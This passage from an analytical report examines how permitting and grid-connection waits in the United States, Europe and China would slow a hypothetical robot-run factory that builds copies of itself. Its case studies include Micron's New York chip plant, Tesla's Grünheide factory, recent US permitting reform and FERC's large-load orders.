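It is unclear how far this opposition would extend to factories. Towns have long competed for factories because they bring jobs, and residents put up with traffic and noise in return. A factory run by robots would employ few people, as data centres do once they are running. It would still bring trucks, noise and a heavy demand for electricity, so it might meet similar opposition.

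Still, the United States has nearly 39,000 counties, cities and towns, so disputes in hundreds of them leave most unaffected. Many of the rest lack suitable land or enough power, but a builder needs only one willing community for each plant and can offer tax revenue or new roads to persuade one. Local refusal is therefore a serious obstacle at a particular site but a much weaker one to building somewhere in the country, unless so many places refuse that the state or federal government intervenes.

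### Micron's plant in New York

Micron's memory-chip complex in Clay, near Syracuse, shows how these procedures fit together on a very large project. The case was favourable in some ways, since the county's development agency had spent years assembling land for a big manufacturer, and local, state and federal leaders all wanted the plant. But the project needed almost every approval a factory can need, because Micron was seeking a federal subsidy and planned to fill roughly 200 acres of wetland, and New York has its own environmental review law.

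The main dates were:

- **October 2022:** Micron announced the project. It expected to prepare the site in 2023 and start construction in 2024.
- **March 2024:** The Commerce Department published its notice of intent to prepare an EIS.
- **June 2025:** Officials released the draft statement for public comment.
- **November 2025:** They published the final statement.
- **January 2026:** Micron broke ground.

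By CEQ's measure, this review took 20 months, less than the 2024 median of about 26. But 39 months passed between the announcement and the ground-breaking, and CEQ's figures would not include the 17 months between the announcement and the notice of intent.

Process delay explains only part of those 39 months. Micron also had to design the plant and negotiate its subsidy, and a slump in memory-chip prices in 2023 gave it less reason to hurry. Even if officials had worked faster, Micron could have cleared trees only in the colder months, to protect endangered bats, so an approval in spring would have been of little use until the following winter. Micron broke ground about two years later than it had first planned, but the dates alone do not show how much of that delay was due to permitting.

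Federal money brought the project under NEPA, and it did not benefit from the exemption that Congress gave many subsidised chip plants in 2024. Even without the subsidy, the project would have needed a federal permit for the wetlands and an environmental study under New York law. A smaller factory on dry land that the town had already zoned for industry would avoid most of these requirements.

### What the courts and Congress have changed

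The Supreme Court made federal environmental reviews harder to challenge in May 2025, when it decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had thrown out the federal approval, partly because the agency had not fully studied the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court held that the agency did not have to study the effects of those separate projects. It also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and depth of a review.

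The same reasoning could matter for factories that build factories. An agency reviewing a wetlands permit for the robot plant would probably not have to study the mines that supply its metal or the factories its robots might later build elsewhere. Each plant would get its own review, if it needed one, and no review would have to consider the growth of the whole industrial base.

Less than 1% of federal actions under the National Environmental Policy Act end up in court, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lawsuits may still cause more delay than that figure suggests, because agencies also write long reviews to protect themselves against possible challenges. Recent environmental impact statements averaged about 1,700 pages, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. Since 2023, the law has generally limited them to between 150 and 300 pages, not counting appendices.

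Congress then passed a much broader reform. Four senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act as S. 5653 on 30 September 2026. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November, using an unrelated House bill, H.R. 2347, to carry the text. CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump* (2026) reports that the House approved it by 249 to 176 on 1 December, and that 46 Democrats voted in favour although their leaders opposed it. President Trump signed it two days later. Heatmap's *13 Thoughts About the Permitting Reform Law* (2026) reports that he promised at the signing that the law would bring new factories, along with highways, power plants and refineries.

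The new law keeps the limits of one year for an assessment and two years for an EIS. According to EconoTimes, it also sets deadlines for later approvals and lawsuits. After an EIS, agencies that took part in the review have 90 days to decide on any remaining federal approvals, and other agencies have 120 days. Opponents have 150 days to bring certain lawsuits under the Clean Water Act.

Deadlines have little effect unless someone can enforce them. After Congress set the two-year limit for environmental impact statements in 2023, Signal Peak Energy, a Montana coal mining company, asked a court to enforce it. The judge ruled that the request was premature, partly because the agency preparing the statement could still meet or extend the deadline. The agency finished the statement in June 2025, about 16 months after the company sued.

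*Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Bookbinder, 2026), a critical legal memo on the senators' bill as introduced, describes unusual penalties for missing the new deadlines. If an agency missed a deadline, its head could not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the work was done. Senior career staff responsible for the review would have to spend at least half of each working week on the overdue case.

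As introduced, the bill also restricted the courts. Opponents would have 150 days, instead of six years, to challenge a NEPA review. If a judge found the review inadequate, the agency would have to correct it, but the project would keep its permit in the meantime. Bookbinder argues that this would in effect repeal NEPA, since a bad review would no longer put a project at risk. But he concedes that judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits over inadequate reviews, especially after *Seven County*. The restriction on courts may therefore change less than its supporters or critics expect. The Senate amended the bill after Bookbinder wrote, so the final provisions may differ.

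The law applies only narrowly to ordinary factories. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), an explainer from a think tank that supports the reform, describes energy infrastructure as the law's main focus. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) lists seven titles in the bill as introduced, covering NEPA, clean water, endangered species, certainty for approved projects, power lines, energy permits and historic preservation. None of the titles is about speeding up Clean Air Act permits, local zoning or building permits.

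The bill directly benefits a factory that needs a federal decision, for instance to fill a wetland. The factory may avoid NEPA altogether, because the bill expanded the list of actions that do not count as major federal ones. The introduced version would also have let a state review replace a federal one if it served the same purpose, which could help in states such as New York. Factories may also benefit indirectly if new power lines and generators get built sooner. Manufacturers were among the business groups that lobbied for the bill, according to *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026).

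Agencies have 180 days, until June 2027, to revise their procedures, so completed reviews will not show any effect for some time. The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that finishing every EIS within two years would eventually raise American GDP by between 0.28% and 0.56%, or up to $164 billion a year. That gain is tiny compared with an industrial base that doubles annually. The estimate is for today's economy, in which equipment and workers also limit construction, but it suggests that long federal reviews are not the main constraint on American industry now.

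Micron's case also shows that a two-year deadline may do little to speed up a factory. Its federal review took only 20 months, and the deadline would not have covered the 17 months before the notice of intent. The law may change nothing for the robot plant on private farmland. Geman notes that the law expands federal authority over where some interstate power lines can go. Congress took no such power over factory sites, so the town board can still refuse to rezone the farm.

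## Waiting for electricity in the United States

A factory with all its permits still cannot run until its utility can supply power. If the utility is short of generating capacity, new power plants may first have to get through the generator interconnection queue. Researchers have tracked that queue for years and know roughly how long plants wait in it. Nobody publishes comparable national records for factories, so it is harder to estimate how long they wait for power.

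### How a power plant gets through the queue

Most regions now study applications in groups, called clusters, instead of one at a time. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes the procedure at PJM, whose grid covers all or part of 13 states. Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025) summarise the national rules in *Queued Up*, an annual survey by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. A proposed plant goes through these steps:

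1. The developer applies, pays a deposit and shows that it controls at least 90% of the site. It must control all of it by the final detailed study.
2. The grid operator adds every plant in the cluster to a computer model of the grid and looks for lines and other equipment that they would overload.
3. The operator divides the cost of the necessary upgrades. In PJM, each developer pays in proportion to how much its plant contributes to the problem.
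4. The developer decides whether to continue. PJM runs three rounds of study, with a decision after each.
5. Developers who remain sign an interconnection agreement, which fixes who pays for what and how the plant may operate.
6. The developer builds the plant, and the grid owner builds the upgrades.

One withdrawal can change the results for the rest of the cluster. Suppose three plants of equal size would together overload a line, and a larger line costs $90 million. Each developer owes $30 million. If one leaves, the operator has to run the study again. The other two plants might still overload the line, in which case each developer would owe $45 million. That could lead a second developer to withdraw and force another study. Or the two plants might fit on the existing line, and neither developer would owe anything for a larger one. Until the new results arrive, neither developer knows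 what its plant will cost.

Late withdrawals do the most damage, and they are common. Rand and colleagues found that developers had abandoned 36% of the projects that signed agreements between 2000 and 2021. The decision points are supposed to make weak projects leave earlier. In May 2026 the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reached the first decision point for one of its clusters. *Queues Are Healing* (2026), a newsletter from the queue-tracking company Interconnection.fyi, reports that developers withdrew 126 projects totaling 28.5 gigawatts (GW) after seeing their results.

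### How long power plants wait

At the end of 2025, projects totalling 2,061 GW were seeking connection to the grid, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of Berkeley Lab's July 2026 figures. All American power plants had a combined capacity of about 1,320 GW a year earlier. But developers will never build most of these projects. Of the capacity they requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was operating by the end of 2025, and they had withdrawn 75%.

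The median project that signed an agreement in 2025 had waited well over three years for it. The median time from request to operation was more than five years. Rand and colleagues report that this median rose from 22 months for plants that opened in 2008 to 36 months in 2015 and 55 months in 2024.

Those totals also include the time after the queue, between signing an agreement and starting operation. The median for this stage rose from 11 months for plants that opened in 2007 to 35 months for those that opened in 2024. Construction takes up some of that time. In California, where the gap has been especially long, Rand and colleagues attribute it mostly to the time developers need to find buyers for their power, obtain other permits and wait for new transmission lines.

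The medians also have survivor bias, because they include only plants that developers finished. Suppose ten developers apply in 2018. Three open their plants after four years, and the other seven are still waiting in 2024. The median for finished plants is four years, even though most of the group has waited at least six. The figures also exclude projects that developers abandoned because of the wait.

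Berkeley Lab had opening dates for only 72% of operating plants. In its 2024 sample, 55% of the plants were in the territory of ERCOT, which runs the grid in most of Texas and connects plants unusually quickly, so the 55-month median probably understates the wait elsewhere. Survivor bias can also exaggerate delays. When a grid operator clears a backlog, many old projects open at once, which raises the median even if new applications are moving faster.

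ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, saves time by letting plants connect before the wider network is upgraded. If lines become congested, it tells some plants to produce less. Since 2010, its applicants have taken an average of about 23 months to reach an agreement. In other regions, developers who chose a lesser service took 35 months, compared with 36 for full service. A paper from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee puts the Texan advantage at about two years and describes a bill that would make other regional operators offer a basic service of this kind.

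Power plants that opened in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those that opened in 2025, according to Interconnection.fyi. Most must have applied around 2021, before FERC's 2023 reforms, so faster studies can explain only part of the drop. The *Generator Interconnection Progress Report* (2026), from the clean-energy trade group Advanced Energy United, puts the 2025 median at 5 years. In June, *Grid operators making 'significant progress' on generator interconnection reform* (Howland, 2026) reported that the group had not yet seen evidence that operators were processing requests faster.

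Failing projects now leave the queue sooner, which is the better evidence of progress. Those that withdrew in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 21 months, compared with 35 in 2025 and 40 in 2024. The median fell even though PJM removed 353 projects that had applied in 2022 and 2023, all of which had waited longer than 21 months. Some withdrawals have causes other than a better process. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* (2026) attributes the wave of withdrawals in late 2025 partly to that year's tax law, which cut support for wind and solar power.

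PJM's reform can also make waits look shorter than they are. PJM stopped reviewing new applications in 2022 and later told the developers to reapply under new rules. In August 2026, PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) announced that 715 projects, totalling more than 200 GW, had entered a process designed to take one to two years, and that no earlier backlog remained. Some of those developers may have been waiting since 2022. A median wait measured from their new applications would leave out those years.

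Even 200 GW of applications may not be enough for the region. If developers built only 13% of that capacity, as they have in the past, PJM would gain about 26 GW. PJM forecast that peak demand would grow by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030. The new rules should raise the completion rate by discouraging weak projects, but some plants, such as solar farms, often produce much less than their rated capacity when demand peaks.

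Regulators have started to let some power plants go first. In June 2026, FERC approved a PJM fast-track review for up to ten projects a year (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for 'shovel-ready' power projects*). Each project must have a capacity of at least 250 megawatts (MW) and be able to start operating within three years.

### What a factory faces

A factory applies to its local utility for a large-load connection. For the 60 MW robot plant, the utility's engineers would add the plant to a computer model that simulates the grid on a day of very high demand several years ahead. They would remove one line or transformer at a time from the model and check whether the remaining equipment could still carry the load at a safe voltage. If not, they would work out what to build, what it would cost and when it could be ready.

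Large users may need further studies. In January 2026 FERC approved an SPP procedure for loads of at least 50 MW, or at least 10 MW if they connect at 69 kilovolts or below. The procedure can require up to three extra studies, one of which simulates very fast electrical disturbances. That study matters because a large site can disturb the grid around it if it suddenly disconnects or its demand jumps. The applicant pays a $10,000 fee and a deposit of $100,000, plus another $200,000 if it needs the simulation.

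SPP also requires these users, which would include a large factory on its grid, to send it live data and to let the grid company disconnect them remotely.

In PJM, local utilities do most of the studies, and PJM mainly checks that their planned upgrades will not harm the wider grid. Utilities generally spread the cost of these local upgrades across all the customers in their area, whereas a power plant's developer pays for the upgrades that the plant makes necessary. This can make connecting a factory cheaper, but it also gives the factory's developer less reason to hold back a doubtful request.

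PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026) notes that PJM has no interconnection queue for loads. Researchers therefore have no regional list of applicants from which to calculate a median wait. Most of the available figures are estimates or targets:

| Utility or region | What the figure covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| American Transmission Company, Wisconsin and nearby | Planning and study, then construction if the job needs a line extension | 6–18 months, then 18–60 months |
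| SPP, central United States | Study of a large load | 90 days |
| PJM, mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest | Study of service for large loads | About 2 years; 1 year under a new proposal |
| Dominion Energy, Virginia | Whole connection for a data centre above 100 MW, as estimated in 2024 | Up to 7 years |

These figures are hard to compare because some cover only studies and others include construction. At American Transmission Company, studies and construction together would take 2 to 6.5 years.

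None of these figures is specific to manufacturers. A factory in northern Virginia would face the same shortage of lines and substations as the data centres there, although a 60 MW request is easier to meet than a much larger one. A manufacturer that can choose between many sites might find a line with spare capacity and need only a new substation. Such a manufacturer has reason to build elsewhere rather than wait Dominion's seven years, so that figure does not estimate its delay.

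### How speculative requests lengthen the wait

Utilities receive requests for far more power than their customers will use. A developer planning one 300 MW data centre may apply to three utilities, creating 900 MW of requests, and build wherever it gets power first. Each utility has to spend engineers' time on the application and may reserve capacity for it. A manufacturer that applies next could learn that the local line is full, or that its factory has to wait for an upgrade that nobody will need once the developer goes elsewhere.

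Total requests can become implausibly large. Large users in ERCOT's territory had requested 226 GW by November 2025, up from 63 GW at the end of 2024, while the highest demand ERCOT had ever met was about 85 GW.

Requests for power can fall sharply when reserving it becomes expensive. In 2025 Ohio regulators required new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they had reserved, even if they used less. Requests to the utility fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. The drop suggests that the original total was a poor guide to future demand, although not all of the withdrawn requests were necessarily speculative. Some may have been for real projects that no longer made financial sense.

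Inflated requests also distort decisions about power plants and transmission lines. Customers may have to pay for idle equipment if planners believe the requests, but a real factory may find too little power available if planners discount them too heavily. PJM now asks utilities for information about how likely each large project is to go ahead. In September 2026, 12 utilities presented their latest figures to PJM for review.

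### FERC's orders of June 2026

On 18 June 2026, FERC issued six orders to grid operators. In its order to PJM, it made a preliminary finding that PJM's terms for large loads appeared unjust and unreasonable, partly because they did not explain clearly how PJM or the utilities would study large users. PJM had 60 days to defend its terms or say how it would fix them, and 30 days to report on how it would secure enough generation.

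FERC suggested applying the 50 MW threshold to a new customer's demand at a single site, though PJM could propose a different definition. Under FERC's definition, the new rules would not apply to any of several 40 MW factories that a company builds on separate sites. The company would avoid the extra requirements but could not rely on the faster studies.

The order limits those studies to 60 to 90 days and suggests ways to discourage speculation: a nonrefundable application fee, financial commitments that increase as the study proceeds, and a requirement to disclose similar requests elsewhere. It also asks PJM to consider equipment that increases the capacity of existing lines and can often be working within one to three years. According to the law firm White & Case, FERC wants large users to guarantee a minimum contribution to grid costs so that other customers do not have to pay if a project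 fails.

A 90-day study would remove much of the process delay before construction, but it would not make the utility build a substation any faster. A factory could still wait years for a line after getting its study results. FERC also left the states in charge of retail supply and of deciding where a large user may build.

The operators could ask for up to 90 more days to prepare new rules. PJM and a group of its transmission owners did so on 28 July, according to FERC (2026). *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026), reports that all six operators filed proposals between 13 and 19 November.

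PJM's joint study of power plants and large users was the most ambitious proposal. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) says it would cut the projected time from two years to one. One year is still at least four times as long as the limit FERC suggested, although the two periods may not cover the same steps. In a statement quoted in Miller's *PJM plan would cut grid connection study time in half* (2026), PJM concedes that neither generation nor transmission is arriving fast enough and describes the speed of studies as the part its planners can influence.

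John Miller of the Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents companies that buy large amounts of power, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (2026) that the plan would slow both power plants and customer connections. Joint studies do carry a risk for factories, because the operator might have to revise a factory's results if a power plant in the same group withdraws.

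The other operators focused on flexible users, rules for customers that bring their own generating capacity, and clearer costs, according to Howland. FERC normally has 60 days to act on such filings, so it could rule by mid-January 2027. Commissioner David LaCerte said in June that FERC would impose its own solutions if the operators failed to solve the problems, Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*.

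### Flexible service and on-site power

A factory may be able to start years earlier if it accepts occasional cuts in its power supply. In June 2026 FERC approved an SPP service that gives large users power when the grid has spare capacity. They can use it for up to seven years while they wait for the upgrades or generating capacity that firm service requires. In its June orders, FERC also told the other grid operators to consider similar options.

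A factory that makes more factories could benefit greatly from accepting occasional power cuts in exchange for an earlier connection. Suppose the robot plant could produce enough for a copy of itself in 12 months with uninterrupted power. If cuts stopped it 5% of the time, it would need about 12.6 months. Waiting two years for firm service would delay growth far more. This calculation assumes that the plant can stop and restart cheaply, which is easier for assembly robots than for a furnace full of molten metal.

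SPP also has a faster route for a new power plant that serves only a large user no more than two substations away. It studies each of these plants individually instead of making them wait for a cluster. An industrial base that built its own power plants could use this route for each new factory, although each power plant would still need a study.

Co-location connects a factory directly to a power plant, on the plant's side of its grid connection. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to create three services for such sites. One provides interruptible power until the upgrades needed for full service are complete. The other two let the user draw up to a fixed amount from the grid, on either firm or interruptible terms, and rely on the neighbouring plant for the rest. A user that draws little from the grid may need fewer upgrades, but the site still has to go through a study.

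A builder can avoid waiting for the utility by generating all its power on site, usually with gas turbines or engines, but it must then get an air permit and order the equipment. Running enough turbines to supply 60 MW could require a major air permit, which takes a long time to get, though some data-centre builders have started turbines without one. The turbines may also take years to arrive because manufacturers have large backlogs.

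Keeping the grid as a backup would mean waiting for the utility's study. It could also be expensive in PJM, where customers have been able to reduce their transmission charges by subtracting any amount of on-site generation from their demand. The National Law Review reports that FERC has now accepted a 50 MW threshold for that practice. A plant with no grid connection avoids the study and the charges, but it has to order even more equipment because it needs spare generators to keep running during repairs and breakdowns.

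## Permits and grid connections in Europe

In the United States, a privately financed factory on dry land can often avoid a federal environmental review. Fewer factories can avoid one in the European Union, because the duty to assess a project depends on its type and likely effects, whoever pays for it. The European Commission's *Simplifying for sustainable competitiveness* (2025), a staff paper on cutting red tape, puts the number of environmental impact assessments in the EU at about 6,000 a year. US federal agencies finish about 127 impact statements a year, but most European assessments are probably much smaller. A typical European assessment costs about €100,000.

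### How EU and national rules fit together

National, regional and local authorities decide whether a factory can go ahead, and EU law sets out what they must check first. The EIA Directive requires an environmental impact assessment for every project on its first list, which includes refineries and integrated steelworks. For projects on its second list, such as foundries, car factories and industrial estates, the authority first decides whether the effects could be significant, a step called screening. The imaginary robot plant, with its electric furnaces and 50-hectare site, would probably need at least a screening.

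The Industrial Emissions Directive requires a separate permit for plants that could pollute heavily, with limits based on the best techniques available in each industry. A paint line needs one if it can use more than 200 tonnes of organic solvent a year, so the robot plant might need one. The directive forbids a company to operate without this permit, and some countries go further. Germany, for example, generally forbids construction without it as well.

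Land use and building standards remain national matters. A German municipality, for example, normally has to adopt a local plan that allows heavy industry before anyone can build a large factory there. The German emissions permit then includes the building permit and most other approvals, but permits to pump groundwater are separate.

*Study on Industrial Permitting Processes in the EU* (Bianchini, Gori and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 countries and divides the permitting process into three phases. In the first, the company designs the plant and studies the site. In the second, authorities check the application and decide on it. In the third, inspectors check that the company has kept to the permit's conditions. Legal deadlines mostly apply to the second phase.

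### How long assessments take

The main official figures come from *Implementation of the revised EIA Directive* (2024), a study for the Commission that collected data from 23 member states. It estimates that an assessment takes 20.6 months on average:

| Step | EU average | National averages | Limit the Commission proposed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | 3.7 months | 1 to 11 months | 60 days |
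| Scoping (deciding what to study) | 3.8 months | 1 to 7.6 months | 30 days |
| Environmental report | 5.3 months | 1 to 18 months | – |
| Public consultation | 2.1 months | 1 to 3 months | 30 to 90 days |
| Authority's conclusion | 3.5 months | 0.3 to 11.8 months | 90 days |
| Final consent | 2.2 months | 0.5 to 15 months | – |

The 20.6-month total is the sum of six averages, each from a different group of countries. Only four countries gave an average for the final consent. Czechia, Finland, France, Ireland, the Netherlands and Portugal reported legal deadlines instead of measured times, and Germany had figures only for wind farms. Only three countries have complete figures. Assessments in Estonia take 22 months on average, with a range of 10 to 42, while the steps add up to about 25 months in Malta and 26 in Denmark.

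A similar study in 2010 found an average of 11.3 months, so assessments appear to take almost twice as long as they did then. Part of the increase may come from a change in what the researchers counted. The 2010 study counted a single final decision, which took 2 months, while the newer one counts a conclusion and a consent, which together take 5.7 months. The Commission nevertheless cites the increase as a sign that authorities have too few staff. Ten countries did name a lack of staff, expertise or resources as a cause of delay, and eight named missing or poor documents, which are often the developer's fault.

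Like the American figures, the averages include roads, wind farms and other projects, so they are only a rough guide to how long a factory might wait.

Legal time limits for industrial emissions permits are much easier to find than data on how long the permits actually take. German authorities have seven months to decide on a major permit once the application is complete and can extend that by three months, but the permit for Tesla's factory near Berlin took far longer.

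### Tesla at Grünheide

Tesla built most of its car and battery factory at Grünheide before it had the final permit. The company announced the project in November 2019, and the permit procedure opened on 3 January 2020. Approval came on 4 March 2022, 26 months after the procedure opened.

Conditions were favourable for Tesla. The municipality had zoned the site for industry about 20 years earlier in the hope of attracting BMW, so the company did not have to begin with a rezoning. According to a press release from the state premier's office (Staatskanzlei Brandenburg, *Landesumweltamt erteilt Genehmigungsbescheid für Tesla-Autofabrik*, 2022), the state set up a task force within ten days of the announcement. The task force met 26 times before the approval.

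German law allows an authority to let construction begin early if it expects to approve the project. The company must agree to pay for any damage and restore the site if the authority refuses the permit. Tesla received 19 of these approvals, each for a further stage of the work, and began building in spring 2020. *Landesamt für Umwelt Brandenburg erteilt Genehmigung für Tesla-Fabrik in Grünheide (Mark)* (2022), a statement from the state environment ministry (MLUK), reports that by the time of the final permit, Tesla had put up many of the buildings, installed much of the machinery and tested it by making up to 2,000 car bodies.

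Opponents went to court to stop the early work. In February 2020 a court halted tree felling while it considered an environmental group's appeal, but let it resume within a week. A longer halt could have delayed Tesla by months, because the nesting season was about to begin. In December 2020 judges stopped some further clearing to protect hibernating lizards and snakes. In June 2021 the Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt (Oder) (2021), the local administrative court, rejected two conservation groups' urgent application to stop the equipment tests.

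The water supply was harder to settle because it needed a separate permit. The local water utility planned to supply the factory partly by pumping more groundwater, and conservation groups challenged its permit. On the day the state approved the factory, the administrative court ruled the pumping permit unlawful, partly because the authority had not properly consulted the public. The state let the pumping continue while officials corrected the error, and Tesla opened the factory on 22 March. A less sympathetic government could have stopped the pumping, leaving a finished and fully permitted factory short of water.

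Tesla itself caused some of the 26-month wait. It changed its application several times and added the battery plant late, so officials had to repeat the public consultation. By the last round they had 813 objections to consider, up from 414 in the first. Tesla handed in its final documents in December 2021 and had its permit within three months, so a seven-month limit that runs from a complete application would hardly have helped.

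In a brief to a German court, Tesla complained that it still had no permit 16 months after applying, and that German procedures treat a factory meant to fight climate change like a coal-fired power station.

Tesla saved nearly two years by building while its permit application was pending. The permit and the construction each took roughly two years, so if Tesla had waited for the final permit and then built at the same pace, it would have opened in early 2024. It still opened more than eight months after its target of July 2021. The permit may not explain the whole delay. Tesla later told the authorities it had found in tests that regular production would not have been possible at the beginning of March 2022 anyway. But it was defending itself against the suspicion that it had started production illegally, so it had a reason to describe the plant as unready.

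Starting construction before the final permit saves less time when construction is fast. At a European chip plant that takes more than two years to build, an early start could keep a two-year permit process from adding any delay. But if robots had finished the Grünheide plant in six months, it would have stood idle for another 20, because Tesla could build and test before the final permit but could not sell cars made there. Tesla would also have far more money tied up in idle factories if it tried to build many at once.

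Tesla already occupied the site, but expanding the plant required a new permitting procedure. In July 2023 an official notice in the Amtsblatt für Brandenburg, *Wesentliche Änderung einer Anlage für den Bau und die Montage von Elektrofahrzeugen* (2023), announced that Tesla had applied for a major change to the plant that would double its capacity to a million cars a year. In a non-binding vote in February 2024, most Grünheide residents who took part opposed clearing more forest for the project, and the council later approved a smaller plan. The Landesamt für Umwelt's *Genehmigungsbescheid* (2024) records that the first partial permit, which gave final approval to one part of the project while the rest remained under review, came in October 2024, 15 months after the notice.

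Tesla did all this under ordinary German law, before the emergency law of May 2022 that sped up gas terminals.

### Deadlines in force and deadlines proposed

The Net-Zero Industry Act, in force since June 2024, sets EU-wide time limits for permits to build factories for clean-energy technologies such as batteries and solar panels. A&O Shearman's *The Industrial Accelerator Act*, a law firm's analysis, lists them:

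| Yearly output of the factory | Ordinary project | Strategic project |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 GW | 12 months | 9 months |
| 1 GW or more | 18 months | 12 months |

These deadlines are a poor guide to how long factories actually wait. The Commission explains that the period starts only when the authority acknowledges that the application is complete, and excludes the time the company spends preparing its environmental report. Authorities can also extend some of the deadlines. A factory that makes general-purpose robots would not normally qualify for these deadlines.

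On 4 March 2026, the Commission proposed the Industrial Accelerator Act, which would help a wider range of manufacturers. A company could send one digital application through a single access point, an approach the European Commission (2026) calls "one project – one procedure". According to the European Parliament, the application would cover every permit an industrial manufacturing project needs, with clear time limits. This procedure would apply to nearly all manufacturing, so the robot plant would benefit. The bill is not yet law. BILL's *Acceleration of industrial capacity and decarbonisation in strategic sectors (Industrial Accelerator Act)*, a page from an AI-generated legislative tracker, shows it in November 2026 with the Council, which represents the member states.

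A separate proposal from December 2025 would set the limits in the table of assessment steps above, plus 30 days to check that an application is complete. An authority that used all the time allowed would take about 10 months. The average times for the environmental report and final consent would bring the total to about 17 months, only three or four fewer than today's average. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating in November, according to BILL's *Speeding-up environmental assessments (Omnibus VIII on environmental legislation)*.

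Authorities often miss existing deadlines. EU law already gives them 90 days for screening, yet Austria, Croatia, Italy, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden all reported typical times above three months. The December proposal would strengthen deadlines for some strategic projects by allowing automatic approval when the authority misses them.

Defence projects may get that treatment sooner. The Brussels Times' *EU strikes deal to streamline defence rules and aid smaller firms* reports a provisional agreement to cap permitting at 102 working days, or about five months, after which the project would count as approved. Countries could make exceptions for grave risks to health or national security. The member states' representatives confirmed the text in June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Acceleration of permit-granting for defence readiness projects* (2026).

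The Commission also proposed faster permits for power lines in its European Grids Package of December 2025. It advised grid operators to give priority to projects that are ready to build, rather than connect projects in the order they applied. For many European factories, that priority could matter more than a faster environmental assessment.

### The Dutch waiting list

Parts of the Dutch grid have no room for new industrial users. At the end of June 2026, regional grid operators had nearly 15,500 requests for power on their waiting lists, up from 15,154 six months earlier, according to operators' association figures reported in Dagblad010's *Meer bedrijven wachten op aansluiting op net voor stroomgebruik* (2026). Another 205 were waiting at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid. TenneT's list includes energy-intensive factories and large batteries, according to a government progress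 report, *Voortgang beleid aanpak netcongestie* (2026).

Most of the requests are much smaller than one from a factory like the robot plant would be. A minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the regional lists held 14,044 requests for a total of 9.1 GW in July 2025. The average request was about 0.65 MW, so the robot plant's 60 MW would equal more than 90 of them. The lists also include public institutions, and the published totals do not show how many applicants are manufacturers.

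Nearly 1,700 requests left the regional lists in the first half of 2026. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take about four and a half years, even with no new requests. Waits vary widely by region, though, and some applicants withdraw. *Transporteurs lopen tegen netcongestie aan* (Transport Online, 2026) reports a claim by the Dutch hauliers' association that companies can wait up to ten years. The association was campaigning against the deposits that companies must pay long before they are connected, so it had reason to stress the worst cases.

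From January 2027, new requests in all or part of 16 municipalities around Doetinchem, in the eastern Netherlands, will go on a waiting list, according to Gelderland Magazine's *Netcongestie Gelderland* (2026). The restriction will last until at least July. Dutch rules let some applicants go first, such as projects that relieve the grid and providers of essential public services. An ordinary factory could fall further down the list as priority applicants join.

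Slow permits contribute to the physical shortage of cables and substations. NVDE's *Groei wachtlijsten voor netaansluiting vlakt af; nog werk aan de winkel* (2026), a statement from the Dutch renewable energy association, estimates that finding space and getting permits for a grid expansion often takes eight years. The association wants two years of talking followed by two years of building. If its estimate is right, a factory that has all its own permits may still wait years for the grid expansion to get its permits.

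Flexible contracts already help some companies, which agree to use less power when the grid is busy. This frees capacity for others without new cables. American regulators have begun to approve similar contracts, known as interruptible services.

### Britain and France

Britain, now outside the EU, has reorganised its queue more drastically. Projects used to be connected in order of application, so speculative ones blocked others that were ready to build. By 2025 the queue had grown to more than 700 GW, several times what the country needed. The National Energy System Operator then began to favour projects that had secured land or planning permission. To be favoured, power plants and batteries also had to fit the government's energy plans. In December 2025 the operator gave priority to 283 GW of generation and storage and moved most of the rest out of the active queue.

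The reform did much less for electricity users. Ofgem, the energy regulator, reported that requests from large users rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025, largely because of data centres. Britain's peak demand is about 45 GW. The government has no target for how many data centres or factories the country needs, so the operator could not use the test it had applied to power plants to remove them from the queue. A manufacturer in Britain faces much the same problem with speculative requests as one in Texas or Ohio.

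France has more power to spare. In 2024 it exported a record 89 terawatt-hours more electricity than it imported, thanks mainly to its nuclear plants. RTE, the transmission operator, offers very large users a fast-track connection, but only at sites it has chosen near strong parts of its grid. It aims to connect them in roughly three to four years, less than half as long as the worst Dutch waits.

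## Permits and grid connections in China

Chinese law requires most of the same approvals as American and European law, and it forbids companies to start building without them. But the state that grants the permits also controls the land and owns the grid, and local officials have long advanced their careers by attracting industry. They can move very quickly for a factory they want. In Shanghai, Tesla needed only about 15 months to get from an agreement with the city government to its first trial cars. Its later factory near Berlin opened 28 months after the company announced it.

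### From land to final acceptance

A builder first needs the right to use a plot, because no private person or company in China can own land. The state owns urban land, and village collectives own most rural land. Local governments sell the right to use an industrial plot for up to 50 years, normally through a public auction or listing. If the plot is village farmland, the government must first expropriate it and convert it to building land. Under national law, the State Council, China's cabinet, must approve the expropriation of more than 35 hectares of arable land, although it has at times delegated this power to some provinces. The robot plant's 50-hectare site could therefore need the State Council's approval if villagers were still farming it.

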